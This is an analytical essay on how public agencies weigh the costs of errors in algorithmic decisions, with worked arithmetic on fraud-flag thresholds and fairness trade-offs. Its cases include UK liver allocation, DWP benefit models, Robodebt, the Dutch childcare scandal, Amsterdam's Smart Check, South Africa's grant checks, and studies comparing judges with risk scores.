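The UK's scheme for allocating livers from deceased donors ranks most adult patients by predicted benefit. It aims to gain more years of life from each liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*. Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose patients according to estimated need. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the two statistical models behind the new score in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. One model estimates how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other estimates how long the patient would survive after a transplant. The score is the difference between the two estimates.

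The scheme counts survival only over the next five years, because its designers lacked longer-term data. Suppose Ana, who is 30, would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one, and Bill, who is 65, would live 1 year without one and 12 with one.

| Years counted | Ana's gain | Bill's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 10 | 7 years | 9 years |
| 20 | 17 years | 11 years |
| Whole life | 37 years | 11 years |

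With a five-year limit, Bill gets the liver even if both models are perfectly accurate. Both patients would survive the whole five years after a transplant, so their ranking depends only on who would die sooner without one. Ana would come first only if the limit were longer than 14 years.

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, says the limit underestimates the benefit to younger people. It quotes a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that the score favoured many older patients over younger ones with severe disease, even when the older patients were too well to meet the minimum criteria for joining the list. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write that some younger patients seemed unable to get a transplant however ill they became.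 According to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* (2023), patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than those over 60, and the gap grew to 156 days under the new scheme.

NHS Blood and Transplant replied, in BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. Evidence from the scheme's first two years supports the second claim: deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. More of the livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and death rates became about equal across ages. A longer wait therefore does not prove that the scheme puts young people at greater risk of dying than older people. The complaint about years of life remains unanswered, because someone who dies at 30 usually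 loses many more years than someone who dies at 65.

Through monitoring, NHS Blood and Transplant found that the score had an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer, and adjusted it to correct this. It also updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, but complaints about age continued. In 2025, it asked patients and families for their views as part of a review of whether to keep the scheme in its current form. The British Liver Trust supported the review, but the outcome does not seem to be public.

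Counting whole lifetimes would put many older patients behind younger ones who are less ill. It could also create odd incentives. Wang and colleagues describe a US proposal to allocate kidneys partly by how long patients would live after a transplant. It was rejected partly because people whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have weakened the incentive for people to look after their kidneys.

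PSC Support also wants the scheme to take account of quality of life, which a score based on survival leaves out. One patient, who had a transplant at 39, had waited more than three years and become too ill to work or do much beyond sleeping on the sofa. "I wasn't living; I was existing," the patient wrote. Those years were a serious loss on the experience account of welfare, but someone in that state who is unlikely to die soon can still get a low score. The charities accept that quality of life is difficult to compare across liver diseases, and ask the authority to start by measuring it routinely.

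## Setting the price of each kind of error

A system that looks for fraud can flag an honest claim, which is a false positive, or miss a fraudulent one, which is a false negative. Unless the system's predictions improve, an agency can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, so it has to decide how much each one matters. The harm from a false positive depends on the decision. A school that tutors a pupil who would have graduated anyway wastes some money, but a benefits office that cuts off an honest claimant can leave a family unable to pay its rent.

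### When to flag a claim

Suppose a system estimates that a claim has a probability p of being fraudulent. Let F be the cost of flagging an honest claim and M the cost of missing a fraudulent one. If the agency flags the claim, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it lets the claim through, the expected cost is p × M. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

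p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

The next table applies the rule when a missed fraud costs 1,000.

| Cost of a false positive | Flag if the probability of fraud is above |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4.8% |
| 250 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 90.9% |

The last row matches the old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An agency that flags every claim more likely than not to be fraudulent is using the third row, and so treats the two mistakes as equally bad, even if nobody there decided they were.

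If each check also takes staff time worth R, whatever it finds, the threshold rises to (F + R) / (F + M). With a false positive set at 250, staff time worth 50 raises the threshold from 20 to 24 percent. The rule also works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 20 percent of the claims with a score of 20 percent turn out to be fraudulent.

### Accuracy when fraud is rare

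Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims, of which 2 percent are fraudulent. Its system catches 80 percent of the frauds and flags 5 percent of the honest claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |

The system classifies 94,700 of the 100,000 claims correctly, so its accuracy is 94.7 percent. An office that flagged nobody would be right about all 98,000 honest claims, and its accuracy would be 98 percent. Accuracy counts a missed fraud and a false positive equally, so choosing the more accurate option would be a mistake here if catching fraud matters much more than avoiding a false positive.

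Three quarters of the flagged claims are honest, even though the system flags only one honest claim in twenty, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1. If each fraud caught is worth 1,000, the 1,600 caught are worth 1.6 million, or about 327 for each of the 4,900 false positives. The system does net good only if a false positive costs less than that on average. If each of the 6,500 checks also costs 50 in staff time, the limit falls to about 260.

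A system can pass this test and still flag too many people. Suppose a false positive costs 200, and the flagged claims fall into two bands. The top band has 1,500 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and the lower band has 5,000, of which 600 are fraudulent. Checking the top band gains 900,000 and checking the lower band loses 280,000, so the whole system produces a net gain of 620,000. The lower band produces a loss because only 12 percent of its claims are fraudulent, below the 16.7 percent needed to break even at these prices.

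The limit also depends on how common fraud is. If only 1 percent of claims are fraudulent and the system's error rates stay the same, it catches 800 frauds and flags 4,950 honest claims, so a false positive can cost no more than about 162. An agency that deters fraud should therefore become more reluctant to flag people.

The value of catching an overpayment is hard to set because the money recovered is a gain to taxpayers but a loss to the person who repays it. Britain's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) treated the two as cancelling out when it assessed new powers to recover overpaid benefits. The DWP counted only the cost of running the scheme, which came to £124.5 million. Few people would give a criminal gang's losses the same weight as taxpayers' gains.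 The case for counting the loss is stronger when a claimant misunderstood a form, and the social value of catching that error may be well below the sum recovered.

### Why two tests of fairness conflict

The average harm from errors can obscure who is harmed. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 claimants, with 40 frauds in A and 10 in B. An agency might want honest people in both groups to face the same risk of being wrongly flagged, and guilty people the same chance of being caught. It might also want a flag to be equally likely to be correct in both groups. The table shows a system that meets the first demand and another that meets the second.

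| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent and honest claimants | 40 and 60 | 10 and 90 |
| **Equal error rates:** frauds caught | 32 (80%) | 8 (80%) |
| Honest people flagged | 6 (10%) | 9 (10%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 84% | 47% |
| **Equally reliable flags:** frauds caught | 32 (80%) | 8 (80%) |
| Honest people flagged | 8 (13.3%) | 2 (2.2%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |

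With equal error rates, more than half the flags in group B are wrong. With equally reliable flags, an honest person in group A is six times as likely to be flagged as an honest person in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this follows from arithmetic. If b is the share of a group that is fraudulent, v the share of its flags that are correct, and t the share of its frauds that the system catches, then

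share of honest people flagged = b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × t.

If v and t are the same for both groups but b differs, the risk to honest people must also differ, unless every flag is correct. The agency could equalise v and that risk by letting t vary. In the example, lowering group A's risk to 2.2 percent while keeping its flags 80 percent reliable would mean catching only about 13 percent of the group's frauds.

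Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone chooses a threshold. Suppose the scores are calibrated in both groups. Suppose also that honest people have the same average score x in each group, and fraudulent people the same average score y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its fraud rate b, so

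b = (1 − b) × x + b × y, and therefore x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b).

The left-hand side is the same for both groups, but the right-hand side is 0.67 for group A and 0.11 for group B. The equation can hold for both groups only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means perfect prediction.

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was partly about how to weigh each kind of error. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. According to *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), a survey of the field, the company behind COMPAS answered by showing that its scores were calibrated. The scores could be calibrated and still produce the disparity ProPublica reported.

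The consequences of a flag can help an agency decide which test to drop, a choice the arithmetic doesn't settle. If a flag leads to a short phone call, the agency has good reason to care most about whether flags are reliable, since unreliable ones waste everybody's time. If a flag stops someone's income, the risk to honest people matters more. The fraud rates also need checking. Group A may seem to have four times as many frauds because investigators have spent years looking there.

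### The conflict in a working system

Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable sums for people waiting for their first payment. The department's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports the model's results for different groups in the year to March 2025.

| Group, and who it is compared with | How often the model flagged them | How often officials then rejected the request |
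|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals, with UK nationals | 2.27 times as often | 0.97 times |
| Aged 16 to 24, with 35 to 44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55 to 65, with 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| People who reported an illness, with those who did not | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

The flags were about as reliable for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, and the small difference could be due to chance, so the model passes the test of equally reliable flags. But when one group is flagged more than twice as often with the same reliability, honest people in that group are more than twice as likely to face a check. DWP called the result inconsistent and said it would retrain the model. Retraining may improve the predictions, but if fraudulent requests really are more common in one group, the model can equalise both the reliability of its flags and honest people's chance of a check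 only by catching a smaller share of that group's frauds.

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is worse. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and officials rejected a much smaller share of their flagged requests. The trade-off doesn't excuse this, because the model did badly on both measures. The department could not check for differences by race, sex or disability, because too few flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes Amnesty International's complaint that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

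DWP defends the model by saying that it finds fraud about three times as well as random checks, that an official makes every decision, and that honest applicants it flags typically wait one extra day. The short delay supports a low threshold, although claimants must also find and send extra evidence. The comparison with random checks is weaker support, because DWP published ratios without the underlying rates. If 2 percent of requests were fraudulent, for example, a threefold improvement would still leave 94 of every 100 flags wrong.

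The savings are small. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, says in the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that officials rejected. He credits the department's wider controls with preventing much more loss. In 2020, auditors had found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth £100 million to £150 million, in 18 months. By 2024–25 the department put the yearly loss at between nothing and £60 million. DWP cannot say what the model cost, so nobody can tell whether it has saved money overall, even before counting the burden on claimants.

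### Debts from averages in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran in various forms from 2015 to 2019, did not use machine learning. It compared the income people reported to the benefits agency each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match, the agency asked the person to explain. If they could not, or did not reply, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

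A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. The tax office correctly records A$26,000 for the year. That averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The resulting debt is false, even though the tax record and the student's own reports are both correct. People with irregular work were the most likely to receive such a demand, and they were also the least likely to have kept years of old payslips.

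In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Robodebt failed even on the government's own measure, the money it would save. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme reported in 2023 that the government had forecast savings of about A$4.8 billion. After the government refunded debts that people did not owe, the scheme had saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, a net loss of A$565 million.

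The forecast left out the time people spent searching for payslips, and their fear. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. It also found that the scheme had moved the burden of proof from the agency to the claimant. This hid the false positives, because people who gave up and paid looked the same in the records as people who had owed the money.

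### Full repayment in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal shows that the consequences of being flagged by a model can matter more than the flag itself. The tax authority used a model to score benefit applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The country's data protection authority found that the model had used nationality as an indicator of risk, which it ruled unlawful and discriminatory.

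Officials also applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her small share of the childcare bill could lose the whole year's benefit. If she had received €10,000 and could not account for €300, she had to repay the full €10,000. If a wrongful demand costs a family €10,000 and a missed mistake costs the state €300, the agency should act only when it is more than 97 percent sure that the parent made a mistake, but in practice it often acted on missing paperwork alone.

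The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned the following month. A better model would have sent fewer innocent families to the investigators, but it would not have helped those who were still investigated. Some families came under suspicion through investigations of whole childcare agencies rather than through the model.

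The harm was difficult to measure even afterwards. Statistics Netherlands found that courts had placed more than a thousand children from affected families in care, and many people took this number as a measure of the damage. But when the statisticians later compared these families with similar ones outside the scandal, they found no sign that the false accusations had made placement in care more likely. The financial ruin was still real, but counting bad outcomes among victims is not enough to determine the harm caused by a false positive.

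### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

The city of Amsterdam set out to avoid these faults with Smart Check, a system to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of its history in June 2025. The developers chose a model whose reasoning people could inspect. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier applications, and left out nationality, sex and age. If the system flagged an application, a caseworker investigated it, but the flag did not stop a payment.

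The model did not use nationality, but in early tests it still wrongly flagged immigrants more often than other applicants, probably because other facts in the records were related to migration. The developers then changed the weights of the past cases used in training, and the gap in the test data shrank.

The city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November. Welfare recipients on an advisory council had opposed it from early on, and doubted that the city should use such a system at all.

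The reversal in the pilot is based on few cases, so it is weak evidence that the correction had caused a lasting bias against Dutch applicants. It is better evidence that fairness measured on old records may not hold for new applicants. The comparison with caseworkers gave the city a simpler reason to stop. Smart Check would have led to more people being investigated without improving what the investigations found, so it could not have been justified as long as a false positive counted as any harm at all. Amsterdam learned this from a pilot lasting a few months, before anyone's payments depended on the model.

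### Bank deposits as income in South Africa

South Africa created its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no other support. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, which is little more than half of what the state calculates a person needs for food alone. New regulations in April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases made the decision of an automated check final. The check searched government databases and looked for income in applicants' bank accounts.

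The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the checks could treat any deposit as income, even a loan or a payment that the applicant was collecting for someone else. The number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government put the target group at about 18.3 million people. The government then cut the grant's budget by billions of rand.

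Some people lost the grant because the 2022 regulations also lowered the income limit, so the fall in numbers does not measure the system's mistakes. But the budget cut shows how a false rejection can look like a success. The state saves R370 a month whether or not the person it rejects qualifies, and only the applicant notices when a rejection is wrong.

The threshold rule gives a rough idea of how careful the checks should have been. If R370 counts four times as much in the hands of a destitute person as in the budget, the agency should reject an applicant only when it is more than 80 percent sure that the applicant does not qualify. A single bank deposit is seldom enough evidence to be that sure.

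In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 25 August 2026. Gaffley notes that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves, but that the state has to monitor whether they meet constitutional requirements.

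### Choosing claims to review in Britain

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model to choose existing claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme that had until then chosen them by simple rules or at random. DWP says that staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warn that the model could put some claimants at a disadvantage.

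The department has a substantial case. Universal Credit overpayments came to £6.7 billion in 2025–26, or 8.5 percent of spending on the benefit, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). In defending the advances model, DWP argued that it had to act on fraud, and that asking every applicant for full evidence would burden far more honest people. It also says in *DWP blocks 1 billion in incorrect payments* that early correction protects claimants, because overpayments can push them into debt. A review can also show that someone is receiving too little.

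But reviews burden claimants, who have two weeks to send the evidence and then answer questions by telephone. The department may suspend payments to those who miss the deadline. Charities told the National Audit Office that the department asks for a lot of information and may not make the process easy enough for vulnerable people. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had gone through a review and concluded that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process.

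Published figures allow a rough break-even calculation. By March 2025 the programme had reviewed 1.15 million claims, cost about £358 million and saved an estimated £581 million. Each year's success rate and number of reviews suggest that about 910,000 of the claims were correct. The net saving of £223 million is about £245 for each of those claimants. The programme does net good if a review harms people with correct claims by less than that on average, counting time, worry and lost income.

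Most people might accept a few hours of paperwork at that price, but a suspended payment could easily cost a poor family more. An earlier DWP scheme, run by a separate risk review team, suspended payments. Stevens's *Risky business* describes a January 2022 debate in which a member of parliament said that 29 of her constituents had lost their payments, one of them for 11 months.

The estimate also depends on how officials count savings. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives expected savings of over £1 billion for the same period, which would raise the limit to about £700. Valuing recovered money at less than its full amount, because the claimant loses it, would lower the limit. At 60 pence in the pound, the £581 million becomes £349 million, which is less than the programme costs.

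A better way of choosing claims could improve these figures. In 2024–25, reviewers found errors in 20 percent of the claims they examined, against the 24 percent DWP had expected. DWP's random sample for the annual fraud statistics also found errors in 24 percent of claims, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because, as DWP points out, the reviews look for large errors while the random sample counts any error above 10 pence. DWP estimates that targeting found about 12 percentage points more error. It would be more useful to compare the new model with random reviews conducted in the same way, counting the money at stake and the people whose claims were correct.

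The department's main measure of success is the money it saves. It reports the money claimants missed out on through their own mistakes (£3.7 billion in 2025–26) separately from its fraud and error statistics. The National Audit Office explains that people have no legal right to this money until they report the change in their circumstances. A model trained to find savings would not be rewarded for finding these claimants, though many may need the money badly.

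In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of the suspicions proved correct, and how the results differed between groups. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) contains the reply, which said that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is compatible with the live test, in which a model selects claims for review and staff may then refer them to investigators. The reply put overall benefit fraud at 2.2 percent but gave no figures on honest claimants whom a model had flagged.

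## Comparing the system with the officials it would replace

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check partly because the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. If the caseworkers had been much worse than the model, the city might have had good reason to keep it. Defenders of delegation point out that officials make mistakes too, so a list of a system's faults doesn't prove that people would be better off without it.

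Research on judges supports this argument. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges even though the cases were randomly assigned, so an applicant's fate could depend heavily on who heard the case. Other studies found signs of the gambler's fallacy, where a judge who has just decided several cases one way becomes more likely to decide the next one the other way. In one experiment on bail, a rule using only two facts best described the decisions of about three quarters of the participants, although judges say they weigh many facts. There is also evidence that judges treat people from other ethnic groups more harshly.

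Some of this inconsistency reflects disagreement rather than error. A strict judge and a lenient one may agree about how risky a defendant is but weigh the two kinds of mistake differently. But the outcome still depends on which judge a defendant happens to get, and a single system with one threshold would end that.

### A right to a better decision

European Union law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2022 the White House proposed that Americans should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate". The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued against a general right of this kind in a 2020 article, *A Right to a Human Decision*. Cary Coglianese, another legal scholar, explains and extends Huq's argument in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review.

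Huq examines the reasons given for a right to a human decision and finds that none justifies it in general. Humans are more accurate than machines only in some cases, and they have biases that are hard to remove. Governments already make many important decisions without giving reasons, from police stops to a supreme court's refusal to hear a case. Human contact does not guarantee dignity, since an official who judges a claimant in a few minutes, perhaps with dislike, may humiliate them more than a machine would. Huq concludes that the state owes people a "well-calibrated machine decision", which must meet standards of due process, privacy and equality as well as produce scores that match real frequencies.

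Coglianese argues that if machines work better "along relevant dimensions", there is at least a presumption against any right to a worse human decision. He expects that people may one day demand machine decisions as a right. According to an essay in Psyche, letting individuals appeal to a human can increase errors. For example, if mostly wealthy parents object to their children's low grades, and the grades were correct, human reviewers may wrongly raise some of them.

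This is a good argument against an absolute right to a human decision. Whether it supports any particular system depends on what the relevant dimensions are. They have to include the number of errors, how much each kind of error hurts, who suffers it, and whether the resulting decisions help people. They should also include cost, delay, and the chance that somebody will notice a fact missing from the records.

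*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) points to another gap in arguments from average accuracy. A rule that works well for most people can be wrong about an unusual person. The paper proposes judging a rule by how much it takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm a mistake would do.

Huq suspects that the demand for human review may be "little more than an aesthetic preference". On the preference account of welfare, even an aesthetic preference would count. But British participants in Dong and colleagues' survey only slightly preferred public servants to an AI that was equally fast and accurate, so their preference could justify giving up only a little accuracy.

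### Missing outcomes

Comparing a system with officials is difficult because the officials' decisions determine which outcomes appear in the records. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases 60, and 12 of the 60 (20 percent) later miss their court date. The judge jails the other 40 because of things not in the file, such as a remark about leaving the state.

A system trained on these records will estimate a 20 percent risk for everyone with such a file and predict 20 missed court dates if all 100 defendants go free. But if half of the 40 jailed defendants would have missed court, the true number is 32, because 12 of the 60 released defendants also missed it. The system looks better than the judge only because nobody saw what the jailed defendants would have done. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, and it also affects benefits offices, which may never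 learn whether the applicants they rejected were honest.

The judge's extra information may also be worthless. If the judge jailed the 40 because they looked sullen, they might, if released, have missed court no more often than the others, and the system's estimate would be right. We cannot tell from the files alone whether the judge's information was useful.

### Bail decisions in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution in New York City, where cases went to judges more or less at random and some judges were much more lenient than others.

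1. They trained a system on past cases to predict, from the facts on file, whether a defendant would miss court if released.
2. They grouped judges by leniency. Because the assignment of cases was random, each group had seen a similar mix of defendants.
3. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record. The system then chose the riskiest of them to jail, until the total number in jail matched that of a stricter group of judges.
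4. They compared the behaviour of the defendants who remained free with that of the defendants whom the stricter judges had released.

For example, suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and 18 of them miss court, while strict judges release 80 and 14 miss court. The system would jail ten of the 90 people the lenient judges released, and six of those ten missed court. That leaves 80 people free, the same number as under the strict judges, but 12 miss court instead of 14. This calculation uses only observed outcomes.

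This method tests only the choice of the extra ten. It cannot show what would happen if the system released any of the ten people whom even lenient judges had jailed. To estimate the effect of letting the system decide every case, Kleinberg and colleagues had to make assumptions about how such people would behave, and they tried several.

In these simulations, the system could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime, but a city could not have both gains in full. With a 41.9 percent cut, a city that jails 300 of every 1,000 defendants would jail 174 instead. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court.

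According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study also found that judges erred in releasing defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous. Judges also tended to release high-risk defendants who faced a minor charge and to jail low-risk defendants who faced a serious one. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it copied their general habits but not their variation from case to case.

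### What the judges may have been trying to do

A judge can look mistaken because the comparison leaves out something the judge cares about. Suppose Gray has a 40 percent chance of missing court and Hill has a 20 percent chance, but Hill has threatened a witness. A judge who jails Hill and releases Gray will score badly on missed court dates, though many people would make the same choice. Evaluating officials by only some of their aims causes omitted-payoff bias, which makes the system look better than it is.

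Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly to limit this problem. A criminal sentence may reflect punishment and deterrence as well as risk, but a New York bail decision has a narrower purpose. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes it as resting on a prediction of whether the defendant will fail to appear.

The researchers also checked other aims that judges might have. In their simulations, the system could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. The gains remained when the researchers accounted for judges wanting to avoid jailing people with jobs or families. The result for violent crime makes it less likely that judges were right to focus on the current charge. But researchers can't check for an aim that isn't reflected in the data.

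Ashesh Rambachan later used the same New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimates that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News reports. Using an algorithm only in the kinds of cases where judges made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Using it in every case gave ambiguous results that depended on how one weighed the aims of policy. The New York evidence therefore supports delegating some decisions to an algorithm more strongly than it supports replacing judges.

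### A trial in Dane County

The New York figures are also based on a court following the system in every case. Researchers ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 to learn what happens when judges receive a score but can ignore it. The court's judicial officers decided whether each arrested person could leave on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or had to deposit cash bail first.

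In a random half of hearings, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine facts about a person's age, charges and criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of new crime, with a separate warning for violent crime. A formula then turns these scores into a recommendation.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40 percent of those in the trial. The table combines the paper's counts with its results for new arrests.

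| | Judge alone | Judge with the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 | 1,891 (calculated) |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Decisions matching the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | |
| Unnecessary cash bail | | No clear change | More than judge alone |
| Releases followed by a new arrest | | No clear change | No clear difference from judge alone |

Cash bail is unnecessary when the person would not have been arrested again after release on a signature bond. Nobody can observe this directly, but random assignment lets researchers measure how the score changed the amount of unnecessary bail. Both halves of the trial should contain the same share of people who would not be arrested again, say 75 in 100. If judges deciding alone release 60 of those 75 without cash bail, the other 15 face it unnecessarily. If judges who see the score release only 58, the number rises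 to 17. The increase would still be two if the true share were 80, so the researchers did not need to know the share.

The comparison with the score alone is less certain, because the trial had no group in which the score alone determined the decision. In the hearings without the score, following the recommendation would have meant demanding cash from 195 people whom the judge released, and their behaviour is on record. It would also have meant releasing 89 people from whom the judge demanded cash, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers therefore calculated the range of results consistent with the data.

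Whether the judge or the score did better depends on how bad each of the two errors is considered. The judge was clearly better if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios, the result is unclear. In the preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) put the corresponding figure for new violent crime at 0.35, so the result is also unclear for someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail. The score was never clearly better, even when either error was counted as 100 times as bad as the other. But the paper's claim that the score alone classifies people worse than the judge is too strong for new arrests overall, because the result is unclear when both errors count equally.

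The researchers also used the language model Llama 3 to decide the same cases from the facts the assessment uses. Its decisions required unnecessary bail far more often than the judge's did. This is poor evidence about language models in late 2026, because the test covered one model from 2024, one set of instructions and a short list of facts.

The full trial of the score as advice to judges had similar results. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that seeing the score moderately changed judges' decisions. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the judge saw the score, compared with 58 percent when the judge did not. But across all scores, 28 percent of people whose judge saw the score were accused of new crimes, compared with 27 percent of the others, a difference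 that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not clearly change either.

Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the scores distinguished poorly between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County, or that bail itself had little effect. They estimate that only about five people in 100 would misbehave after a signature bond but not after having to pay bail. If so, even perfect predictions could have prevented misconduct by at most about five people in 100, making this another case in which acting on high risk would bring little benefit.

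The trial is the best available evidence on how a risk score affects judges' decisions, but it doesn't refute the New York simulation. It tested a simple points system in a county where judges chose between two kinds of release condition. The New York system was a more complex model, and its simulated gains came from changing who went to jail. The trial does show that a court cannot assume that giving judges a score will produce the gains found in a simulation.

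### Risk scores in Virginia

In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk score to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but that the score led to no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment. In the 2019 version of the paper, judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

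Judges often gave young defendants lighter sentences than their risk scores suggested. Youth raises a defendant's score because young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy because young people seem less to blame. A judge who shows mercy to a 19-year-old may have predicted the risk correctly and chosen to give it less weight. If researchers judged sentences only by reoffending, that choice would look like a mistake.

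Some departures from the score were harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges also deviated according to defendants' jobs, marital status and race. Black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations implied, which suggests bias.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. These results are tentative because the simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which is the selective-labels problem. If they are right, following every recommendation would have achieved the legislature's main aim and ended both judges' leniency towards young defendants and their harsher treatment of Black defendants.

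Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a more favourable 2019 analysis, in which Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies. The use of risk tools was associated with less imprisonment (an odds ratio of 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85). If half of defendants would otherwise go to prison, an odds ratio of 0.63 would reduce that to 39 percent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts that adopted a tool may have been trying to imprison fewer people anyway, so the null results from Dane County deserve more weight.

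### Conditions of a fair comparison

A comparison is fair when the system and the officials handle a similar mix of cases. If a benefits office gives software the simple online claims and staff the complicated ones, the software will make fewer errors, even if it would do worse than staff on any given claim. Assigning cases at random prevents this bias, and an agency can do it even where the law requires a human to make the final decision.

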